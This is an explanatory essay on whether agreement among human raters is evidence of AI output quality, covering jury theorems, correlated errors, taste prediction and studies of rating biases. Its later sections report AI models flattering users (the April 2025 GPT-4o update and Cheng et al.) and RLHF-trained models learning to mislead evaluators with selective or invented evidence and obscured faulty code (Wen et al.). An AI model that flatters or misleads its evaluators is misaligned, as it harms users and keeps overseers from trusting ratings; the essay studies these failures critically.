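Ghafouri and colleagues think that how a developer responds to disagreement between raters should depend on its cause. If raters have different values, the developer might offer them different models, but if they have read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. The two causes can overlap. Ben may read "helpful" as supportive because he thinks a distressed person needs comfort most, and a clearer question would then remove the ambiguity but not his disagreement with Ana.

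### What people say they value and what they reward

Before rating any responses, PRISM participants scored how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these stated priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 responses from 21 models. It compares responses to the same prompt, so the results do not reflect differences between prompts or between generous and strict raters.

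They first measured seven attributes of each response from its text. They counted numbers and capitalised words to measure factual content, and cautionary phrases to measure safety. If people reward what they say they value, those who put factuality first should favour fact-dense responses more than others do. Across the seven attributes, this difference averaged 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero.

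The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. People who cared more about an attribute gave higher scores to models that others found strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 in a matching analysis that used the text measures. The effect was about zero when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute. So the first result does not show that people are ignorant of their own priorities, because a text measure such as a count of capitalised words is a poor measure of how factual a response seems to a reader.

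It is less clear what makes a response seem factual to readers. Longer responses received higher scores, although the survey had not asked about length, and participants also perceived them as more factual. A rater could honestly say that she chose a response for its facts when its length had helped make it seem factual. Her vote would then be a judgment about factuality and not simply a liking, but the judgment might be wrong.

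People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, but how they ranked the seven attributes did not predict how much credit they gave. The automatic rules for finding these requests caught only about a fifth of them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence that people differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they reward length. This need not conflict with the erratic scores that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, because unstable estimates of a person's tastes are weak evidence that the person has no stable preferences. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated that person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. But the correlations were nearly as low for simulated raters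 who had stable tastes of the estimated strength. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is too little data to separate a person's tastes from chance variation.

For the same reason, knowing more about a person did little to help predict her choices. A model that ignored individual differences was right 65.8 per cent of the time about which of two responses a person would score higher. Adding the most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average rater raised it by 1.11. These figures come from short conversations with the models of late 2023. Personal information might be more useful to a developer who had hundreds of ratings from each person.

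## When agreement among raters is evidence of quality

In the vote on answers A and B, 62 of 100 raters chose A. This result is evidence that A is better only if it is more likely to occur when A is better. The same is true of any evidence, just as a dog's barking is a sign of burglars only if the dog barks more often when burglars are around.

### The likelihood test

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds you gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the new odds. An observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is not evidence for or against the claim.

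Suppose a rater gives high scores to 80 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of poor ones. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and if good and poor answers are equally common, 80 per cent of the answers with high scores are good. Now suppose that half of the good answers and half of the poor ones are fluent, and that the rater gives every fluent answer a high score regardless of its content. She judges the rest as before.

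| Share of answers that are fluent | Good answers with a high score | Poor answers with a high score | Likelihood ratio of a high score | High-scoring answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Half | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

When half of the answers are fluent, good answers get high scores more often than before, so a developer who looked only at the good answers would think the rater had improved. In *Collective Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian List avoids this mistake by measuring accuracy with two numbers. Positive reliability is the chance that someone accepts a claim when it is true, and negative reliability is the chance that they don't accept it when it is false. For the claim that an answer is good, fluency raises this rater's positive reliability from 80 to 90 per cent but lowers her negative reliability from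 80 to 40 per cent.

The rater's low scores are as informative as before. When half of the answers are fluent, she gives low scores to 10 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of poor ones, so a poor answer is still four times as likely as a good one to get a low score. A developer who records the style of each answer can also still learn from her high scores for plain answers. If good answers were fluent more often than poor ones, her high scores for fluent answers would be some evidence of quality too, but the developer could get the same evidence by checking the style.

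The test also works for votes. If each rater has the same chance, p, of choosing the better answer, and they judge independently, then the 62 votes for A and 38 for B have a likelihood ratio of

(p / (1 - p))^(62 - 38)

Suppose output A beats output B by 24 votes, and each rater independently has probability p of choosing the better output. With p at 0.6, this result is about 17,000 times as likely if A is better than if B is. With p at 0.51, it is only 2.6 times as likely, and with p at 0.45, it favours B by about 120 to 1. So a developer can't tell how strongly the vote supports A, or even whether it does, without some idea of how good the raters are at this kind of comparison.

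### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how often a majority is right. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, each choose between two options, one of which is correct. Then

P(majority correct) = the sum, from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n, of [n! / (k!(n - k)!)] × p^k × (1 - p)^(n - k)

Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly k people are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. The theorem has two conditions:

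- **Competence:** everyone has the same chance of being right, and it is greater than one half.
- **Independence:** one person's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is.

If both hold, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. List compares the votes to tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Ten tosses may easily produce more tails than heads, but a thousand almost never will.

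| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.51 | 53% | 58% |
| 0.45 | 37% | 16% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater is right less than half the time, a majority of 101 raters is less likely to be right than a majority of 11. A large enough group is very likely to reach the right answer even when each rater is right only slightly more than half the time. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 voters who are each independently right 51 per cent of the time would have a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

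Raters who are competent about each part of a question can still be incompetent about the whole. List gives the example of a university committee deciding whether to give someone a permanent post, which requires excellence in both teaching and research. Suppose that an answer is good only if it is both accurate and clear, and that each rater is right about each part 65 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that a rater recognises a good answer as good is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 per cent. A majority of 101 such raters would accept a good answer only about 6 per cent of the time. If they voted on accuracy and clarity separately, both majorities would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A developer who asks only for an overall verdict may therefore get worse results from a larger crowd.

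The theorem also assumes that raters are equally competent. If two people who are right 60 per cent of the time join one who is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes, larger groups need not do better once competence varies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, one way to restore the advantage of size is to draw each group at random from the same pool, so that the larger group doesn't consist of the best people plus some worse ones. Arena comes closer to this than a company that hires its best experts first and then adds weaker ones. But according to *Bridging Dependence*, the theorem also assumes that there are exactly two options and that everyone picks one, whereas Arena's visitors can also vote for a tie or say that both answers are bad.

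### Why large groups can be wrong

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, think it is plainly false that a large democracy would almost never err on a yes-or-no question, as Condorcet's conclusion implies. They trace the mistake to the assumption that voters' judgments are independent. They imagine a government that asks economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to each other. The advisers will still probably be right together or wrong together, because they all read the same published figures, in which the banks look healthier than they are, and most of them rely on the same theories. Even weather that gives them all headaches would make their errors coincide.

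Keeping votes secret stops raters from influencing each other, but it can't remove the influences they share. Raters who work alone still see the same two texts and read the same instructions, and a confident tone may mislead many of them at once.

One way to repair the theorem is to hold these shared influences fixed. Among advisers who have all seen the same misleading figures, one person's error no longer makes another's more likely, because the figures already account for what their errors have in common. But this makes it harder to meet the competence condition, that each person is right more often than not. People who meet it across all questions may still usually be wrong on questions with misleading evidence. Holding more circumstances fixed therefore makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that everyone is competent in every case.

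Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace competence with a weaker condition, which they call a tendency to competence. People's chance of being right must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount, so a chance of 0.7 must be at least as common as a chance of 0.3. Assuming this, and that people's judgments are independent once the circumstances are fixed, they prove that large groups are more likely to be right than small ones but still fallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side.

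Suppose that 80 per cent of comparisons are straightforward, and each rater is right on these 70 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are misleading, and each rater is right on them only 30 per cent of the time. Overall, a rater is right 62 per cent of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority is right | Condorcet's prediction for raters who are right 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
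| 11 | 75% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 99% |

Adding more raters will not raise the figure in the middle column above 80 per cent. In the misleading cases, larger groups are more likely to be wrong. The program that deletes Ana's photographs would be one of these cases if its charming explanation persuaded most of the people who read it without running the program.

This changes the advice about letting raters talk. Dietrich and Spiekermann think discussion can help, because people who share what they know may turn a misleading case into a straightforward one. For example, a rater could tell the others about the deleted photographs. On Condorcet's version, discussion looks dangerous because it makes votes depend on each other. Discussion could also spread a mistake, so the benefit depends on what people have to share.

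### Errors that raters share

Statisticians summarise the effect of shared influences with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one rater's error makes another's no more likely, and 1 if the two always go wrong together. When every pair of raters has the same correlation, the average of n judgments has a variance of

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n - 1)r)

where σ² is the variance of a single judgment. An average of m independent judgments has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

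m = n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters, m, is 100/10.9, or about 9. With 1,000 raters it is 9.9. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges, m can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this case. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of people a developer would need. At a correlation of 0.1, matching 9 independent raters takes 81 people, matching 9.9 takes 891, and matching 10 is impossible.

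Even a correlation as small as 0.1 between raters would widen the 95 per cent confidence interval around A's 62 per cent of the vote. The interval runs from 52 to 71 per cent if the raters are independent, but would run from roughly 31 to 93 per cent with the correlation. A developer could then no longer be confident that most people would choose A without the influence the raters shared that day.

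The mix of straightforward and misleading comparisons in the last example produces almost the same correlation, about 0.11, so 101 raters count as between 8 and 9 independent ones. If nine independent raters were each right 62 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 77 per cent of the time, close to the 80 per cent for 101 raters in the table's middle column. The two percentages differ because the effective number of raters describes how precise an average is, rather than how often a majority is right.

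Splitting raters into groups that don't share influences helps much more than adding people to one group. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, five groups of 200 people counted as about 48 independent raters, nearly 10 per group. If all 1,000 people had shared the same conditions, they would have counted as 10.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken agreement among AI judges as evidence. Nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error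 rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent predicted for independent judges. Giving more accurate models more weight recovered little of the lost accuracy.

Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it differed from most people, so the study can't detect errors that the people shared. If the human majority was wrong about some sentences, models that were right about them were counted as making the same error, which raised the measured correlation. The result is still a good reason not to treat a unanimous verdict from AI judges as near-certain, and it seems to extend beyond sentences. When the models chose between pairs of responses, the nine again counted as about two independent judges.

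The effective number also doesn't account for any bias that is the same in every case. Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 100 and each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table gives the typical error of the average score (the square root of the average squared error) when the raters are independent, when their errors have a correlation of 0.1, and when they also all overrate confident answers by 5 points.

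| Raters scoring a confident answer | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Correlated errors and a shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 8.1 |

Adding raters makes the average more reliable in every column but doesn't reduce the 5-point bias. Pairwise comparison removes the bias only when both answers are equally confident, because the extra points then cancel out. The same people can also make both random and shared mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more permissive. If the more consistent raters were right, averaging in more of the less consistent ones would make the verdict steadier but still too lenient.

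### What competence means on each view

Treating agreement as evidence of quality assumes that raters can be right or wrong. For an objectivist, a rater's competence is the chance of choosing the better output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems need a fact about which option is correct that doesn't depend on the vote itself. That fact can still depend on some people's responses. If the better poem is the one that suitable judges would prefer, 100 ordinary raters can be right or wrong about which poem that is. But if "better" meant "chosen by most of these 100 raters", the majority would be right by definition, and their agreement would not be evidence of anything beyond the vote.

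A relativist has to ask how competent raters are by a particular standard. In the earlier model, 65 per cent of raters had a standard that favoured A, 35 per cent had one that favoured B, and everyone misapplied their own standard 10 per cent of the time. A rater picked at random is right 62 per cent of the time by Ana's standard, which favours A, and 38 per cent of the time by Ben's, which favours B. If we choose 101 raters at random, their majority has about a 99 per cent chance of being right by Ana's standard and a 1 per cent chance by Ben's, so it is an excellent guide for Ana, but Ben would do better to choose the output it rejects.

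On the contextualist form of the satisfaction view, a rater is competent if she can tell which answer meets her own standard. Even perfectly competent raters could split 62 to 38, because each is answering a question about her own standard. The theorem doesn't apply because there is no single question for the majority to be right about, though the poll is more accurate if people can tell what they like. On pure expressivism, no vote is right or wrong, so p is undefined. A defender of either form can still use the theorem if the developer asks a factual question about what people like, such as which answer most users would prefer.

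What the developer wants from raters therefore matters as much as what quality is. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who supply training data. They may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Evidence can concern either the output itself or what a community thinks of it, so agreement can mean four things:

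| What the developer asks | What agreement among raters suggests |
|---|---|
| Which output fits company policy? | They have learned what the designers want |
| Is this output true? | They may have found the right answer |
| Does this output offend you? | Opinion in the community is fairly uniform |
| Should the system be allowed to produce this? | The decision has wide support |

Coyne argues that developers can use agreement to check the ratings when raters have a standard to converge on, either a fact or the designers' wishes. Agreement is the wrong check when raters represent the range of opinion in a population, since an accurate sample of a divided public should disagree. Jury reasoning can justify reducing a vote about a fact to a single yes or no. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages, because they show how opinion is divided.

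Many instructions don't make clear which role raters have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about presidential elections, in which voters may be choosing the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The question "Which answer is better?" is similarly ambiguous. A developer who chooses one interpretation after collecting the ratings can't assume that the raters shared it.

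### What a crowd can predict about your taste

Other people's ratings can be useful evidence even where there is no common truth about quality. Someone choosing a film wants to know whether she will enjoy it, and she can be wrong about that. Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, asked whether a crowd could help people make more accurate judgments about their own enjoyment. In their model, this depends on three things:

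- taste discrimination, meaning how clearly people can tell what they like from what they don't;
- how diverse the crowd is;
- how similar the crowd's preferences are to those of the person making the decision.

A standard formula for averages, simpler than their model, shows how similarity and diversity interact. Let s be the average correlation between your ratings and those of each other person, and d the average correlation among the others. If everyone's ratings are equally spread out, the average rating of k other people has a correlation with yours of

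s√k / √(1 + (k - 1)d)

The formula contains the same term, 1 + (k - 1)d, that reduced the effective number of raters. If the others all had identical tastes, d would be 1, and asking ten of them would be no better than asking one. If s and d are both 0.11, the correlation with your ratings is 0.11 for one person's ratings, 0.25 for the average of ten people's, and 0.33 for the average of 250 people's, so most of the benefit comes from the first few opinions.

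IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, a summary from Müller-Trede's business school, describes two laboratory studies in which Müller-Trede and colleagues tested their model. In one, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the other, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, and then watched and rated them a week later. In both studies, a simple average of other participants' judgments helped predict how much a given person would like something. Crowds of 10 to 15 could be enough if they combined diversity with similar tastes.

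People who were unfamiliar with a kind of thing gained from almost any outside opinions, while those who knew it well gained more from people with similar tastes. A newcomer's own judgment is a noisy guide to what she will like, so even a crowd with rather different tastes can improve on it, but the same crowd may make an expert's clearer judgment worse.

The film study resembles a common situation in rating, where someone reads an answer now and finds out later how well it served her. Averaging many people's ratings can cancel out hasty first impressions. But a misleadingly good clip will tend to make everyone who watches it expect too much, just as a charming explanation will make readers expect too much of the program that comes with it.

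In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) show that a crowd's average rating predicts some people's preferences much better than others'. They tested rules for predicting which of two jokes a person would rate higher, using data from 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. Following one other person chosen at random was right about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Following the average of a community of 250 was right more than 70 per cent of the time for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than chance for people whose tastes ran against the majority's.

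One remedy is to follow people with similar tastes, but it takes time to identify them. In the simulations, rules that relied heavily on similar people beat the average of the whole community only after a person had rated about 15 jokes. With fewer ratings, people who seemed similar had often agreed by luck. Following only the most similar person did not work well either. Tastes in jokes agreed only weakly (the average correlation between two people was 0.11), and people may agree more about explanations or code. But the result supports the contextualist's point that a poll is evidence about your own preference only if your standard resembles the raters'. It also suggests that someone who knows little about her own taste in a subject may do best to follow the majority.

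Hired raters have to predict what other people will like. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, asked people how much they liked paintings and pieces of music, and how much they thought an average person would. The average of a person's two answers predicted other participants' ratings better than the person's own liking did, especially when the person had unusual tastes. For paintings, the average also predicted better than the person's guess about the average person, but for music there was no clear difference. A company whose raters judge answers to other people's questions could ask them both questions and average the results. It would learn more about which answers users will like, but not whether those answers are correct.

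### Conditions for treating agreement as evidence

A developer who only wants to know what people prefer needs a clear question and a representative sample. To treat agreement as evidence that one output is better than another, a developer needs more:

- Raters answer a common question. A developer can check this by asking some of them to explain in their own words what they were choosing between.
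- They share a standard, or the developer has said whose standard counts. Otherwise the majority may be a good guide for some users and a bad one for others.
- They have access to what matters. For a program this means running it, and for a factual claim it means time to look it up.
- They do better than chance on the kind of comparison at issue. A good average across all comparisons isn't enough, because it can hide a group of misleading cases in which most raters are wrong.
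- Their errors don't all go one way. Raters with different backgrounds and working conditions are less likely to make the same mistake, although a text that misleads nearly everyone will mislead them too.
- Nobody has selected the outputs for their ability to win ratings. Training a model to please raters can make high ratings more common among poor outputs as well as good ones, which brings the likelihood ratio of a high rating closer to 1.

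## How pooled ratings compare with independent checks of quality

If raters tend to choose the better answer, their votes should match other evidence about which answer is better. Researchers have looked for that evidence in careful searches for errors, expert verdicts, tests with known answers, and what people intend to do after taking an AI system's advice. Each of these covers only part of quality. An answer can be free of errors and still confuse its readers, and experts can all miss the same problem. On the satisfaction view, a mismatch wouldn't show that a rating was wrong, but anyone who treats pooled ratings as a measure of quality has to expect them to match the other evidence.

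### Factual errors and confident wording

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) reports an early test using models from 2023. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misreporting of material in the prompt lowered it much less.

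A further experiment suggests that raters often failed to notice false statements, rather than noticing them and not minding. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the outputs, and the three researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The table shows the rate of errors the researchers found minus the rate the crowdworkers found, in percentage points.

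| Instruction to the model | Factual errors | Misreporting of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 5 | 8 |
| None | 16 | 11 |
| Write assertively | 22 | 17 |

Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they contained fewer errors for crowdworkers to miss. That can't be the whole explanation, because the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. However, the researchers knew what they were testing for, and they concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

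Asking raters a narrower question, such as whether an answer contains factual errors, doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with answers to other prompts. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these answers, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. Their low opinion of the answers overall seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

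In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had models generate deliberately flawed answers, then had crowdworkers, experts and AI judges rate them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Citations ought to help, since they let a rater check what she is told. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 choices that 102 researchers had made between AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers could open the cited sources. Hou and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer in that feature grew by one standard deviation:

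| Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 points |
| More citations in total | -3.5 points |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 points |
| Greater length | -1.2 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, PhD-level raters also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

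These raters didn't simply reward an answer for looking well sourced, and they gave no measurable credit for length. But Hou and colleagues had no separate record of which answers were accurate. An answer with fewer citations might have been easier to read or might have left out the evidence for half its claims, and the raters' choices don't show which. The study's four AI judges, which could not open the sources, all favoured varied citations more strongly than the human raters did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. A developer who replaces expert raters with such judges may therefore reward the appearance of good sourcing more.

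### Where ratings and other checks agree

Crowds do much better when a fault is easy to see. In tests by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers rated an answer to the wrong prompt below its rival more than 97 per cent of the time. They also agreed closely on whether a model had refused a request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether it had made a factual error (0.64), which takes more effort to check.

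Votes also match expert judgment fairly well when one model is much stronger than the other. In Arena's founding paper, Chiang and colleagues compared visitors' votes with the verdicts of graduate students, who judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them and looked up facts when necessary. Each comparison set GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, against a clearly weaker model. The students agreed with the voters in 72 to 83 per cent of cases, fairly close to the rate at which they agreed with each other, about 79 to 90 per cent.

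Some of that agreement is expected simply because one model is stronger than the other. Two people who each pick the stronger model 80 per cent of the time will agree in 68 per cent of cases, even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. The observed agreement supports using votes to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it gives less reason to trust them when two models are nearly equal.

In all of these cases, raters could see what mattered by reading the answers, or the gap in quality was large enough to show in the pooled ratings despite many individual mistakes. Ana's request for a program to sort her photographs would meet neither condition if the two programs looked equally competent. Raters would not notice that one of the programs deletes files, though they would notice if a model refused to write one.

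### Expert and lay readers

Nobody can check a poem for correctness, so researchers who study writing compare lay readers with trained ones. Porter and Machery (2024) asked people with no special knowledge of poetry to tell poems by ten well-known poets from imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Hume would say that these readers were misled on a first reading, but the study had no expert readers to compare them with.

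*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared the preferences of expert and lay readers. Writers with graduate training and several AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared them blind. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages (an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality, where 1 would mean no preference), while lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages (an odds ratio of 1.87), and lay readers also shifted toward them.

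So expert and lay readers don't differ by a fixed amount. The experts objected to something in the first set of passages that many lay readers missed or didn't mind, and the extra training seems to have removed it. An objectivist would say that the experts noticed real faults, while a relativist could answer that they had learned the same standard from similar writing courses. The results fit both explanations, but a developer who had asked only lay readers would not have known that the experts objected.

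In one case, ordinary users and experienced raters agreed with each other but not with benchmarks. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, many users publicly asked for the older model back, although GPT-5 did better on benchmarks. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had both models answer 50 requests for help from an online forum about self-discipline. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others used to giving advice then rated the answers without being told who or what had written them. They preferred GPT-4o on every measure except one: they found it slightly more inclined to please people than to guide them.

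These raters also ranked both models above the forum's most upvoted replies, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. The forum's voters had no AI answers to vote for, so this ranking doesn't show that they chose badly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may not technically be experts, and the raters could only predict which advice would help.

### Flattery and the rater's own interests

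People can like advice that leaves them worse off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which people got advice about interpersonal conflicts from either a sycophantic model, which tended to take their side, or a model that didn't. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its responses higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

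Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause in the responses and found that the sycophantic model's were much less likely to mention the other person or take that person's point of view into account. Users can't easily tell what such an answer leaves out, so they have little reason to rate it lower.

Users' ratings went up while the advice became more one-sided, so developers can't rely on those ratings to detect this fault. This holds even though the experiments measured what people intended to do, not how their relationships turned out, and even though being less willing to make peace isn't always a mistake, since sometimes the other person is at fault.

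OpenAI had already released a model with the same fault. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Before the launch, most of the formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched it.

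OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on the company's user forum. It later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Outsiders can't test this diagnosis without access to the training, but it fits what Cheng and colleagues found later, because people who rate agreeable answers more highly will teach a model to agree with them.

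### Why the link weakens when models train on ratings

Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is its quality plus its appeal, where appeal covers anything else that raters respond to, such as length, confidence or flattery. A developer generates 100 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and

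expected gain in quality ≈ 2.5 × (covariance of quality and score) / (standard deviation of score)

The gain therefore depends on how much the candidates differ in quality and in appeal, and on how the two are related.

| Spread of quality | Spread of appeal | Correlation between quality and appeal | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 0 | 35 | 18 |
| 3 points | 10 points | 0 | 26 | 2 |
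| 3 points | 10 points | -0.5 | 22 | -2 |

In the top row, choosing by ratings works well, although half of the gain in score comes from appeal. In the middle row, the candidates are about equally good, as they might be once a model is strong, so nearly all of the gain comes from appeal. In the bottom row, whatever makes an answer appealing also tends to make it worse, as when a model flatters a user and doesn't mention her mistakes. Choosing by ratings then lowers quality while the score rises by 22 points.

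Training with a reward model pushes a model towards high scores in much the same way, and can push harder. The problem is not limited to human ratings. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) describes older systems that developers trained to share as many words as possible with a reference answer. These systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well.

Wen and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects human judgment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to solve programming problems, using tasks with known right answers, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct. After the training, people approved more of the outputs, but the models were no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the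 questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read. People with several hours would have caught more of the errors, but paid raters don't usually have that long.

Hosking and colleagues offer weaker evidence that training on human preferences makes models word their answers more confidently. Meta had trained Llama 2 on a large number of human preferences, and it wrote more assertively than another company's model when raters judged the two equally good. But the models also differed in many other ways, which might explain the result.

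In a more recent experiment, described in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of one model the same amount of training but drew different shares of the training data from Arena. They tested the three models on ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares answers to 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

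| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score stayed roughly level. Singh and colleagues suspect that such gains reflect fitting to Arena more than general progress. Arena objects that the experiment used an AI judge and no human votes, so it can't show how much a model would gain on the real site. MMLU also doesn't test what people mostly ask chatbots to do, so a model trained on visitors' questions may have become better at answering them without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test. The experiment shows that the two measures can diverge, but not which one reflected quality.

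### Length, layout and tone on Arena

Arena's own staff have published some of the best evidence about what its voters reward. For its style control, LMSYS estimated how much length and layout affected votes. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between two models of equal strength, a lead of one standard deviation in relative length would turn an even vote into about 56 to 44. Adjusting for all four features moved some models a long way:

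| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Arena later did the same for emoji and tone, using an AI model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat them 64 per cent of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54 per cent of the time. Arena thinks the very negative answers won because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and enjoy the result.

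The effect of length on ratings raises a question of validity, though nobody has shown that all of it is bias. LMSYS concedes that longer answers may also be better, for example because they set out their reasoning. In that case, adjusting for length removes some of the credit they deserve. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of substance, which would mean showing people the same content at different lengths.

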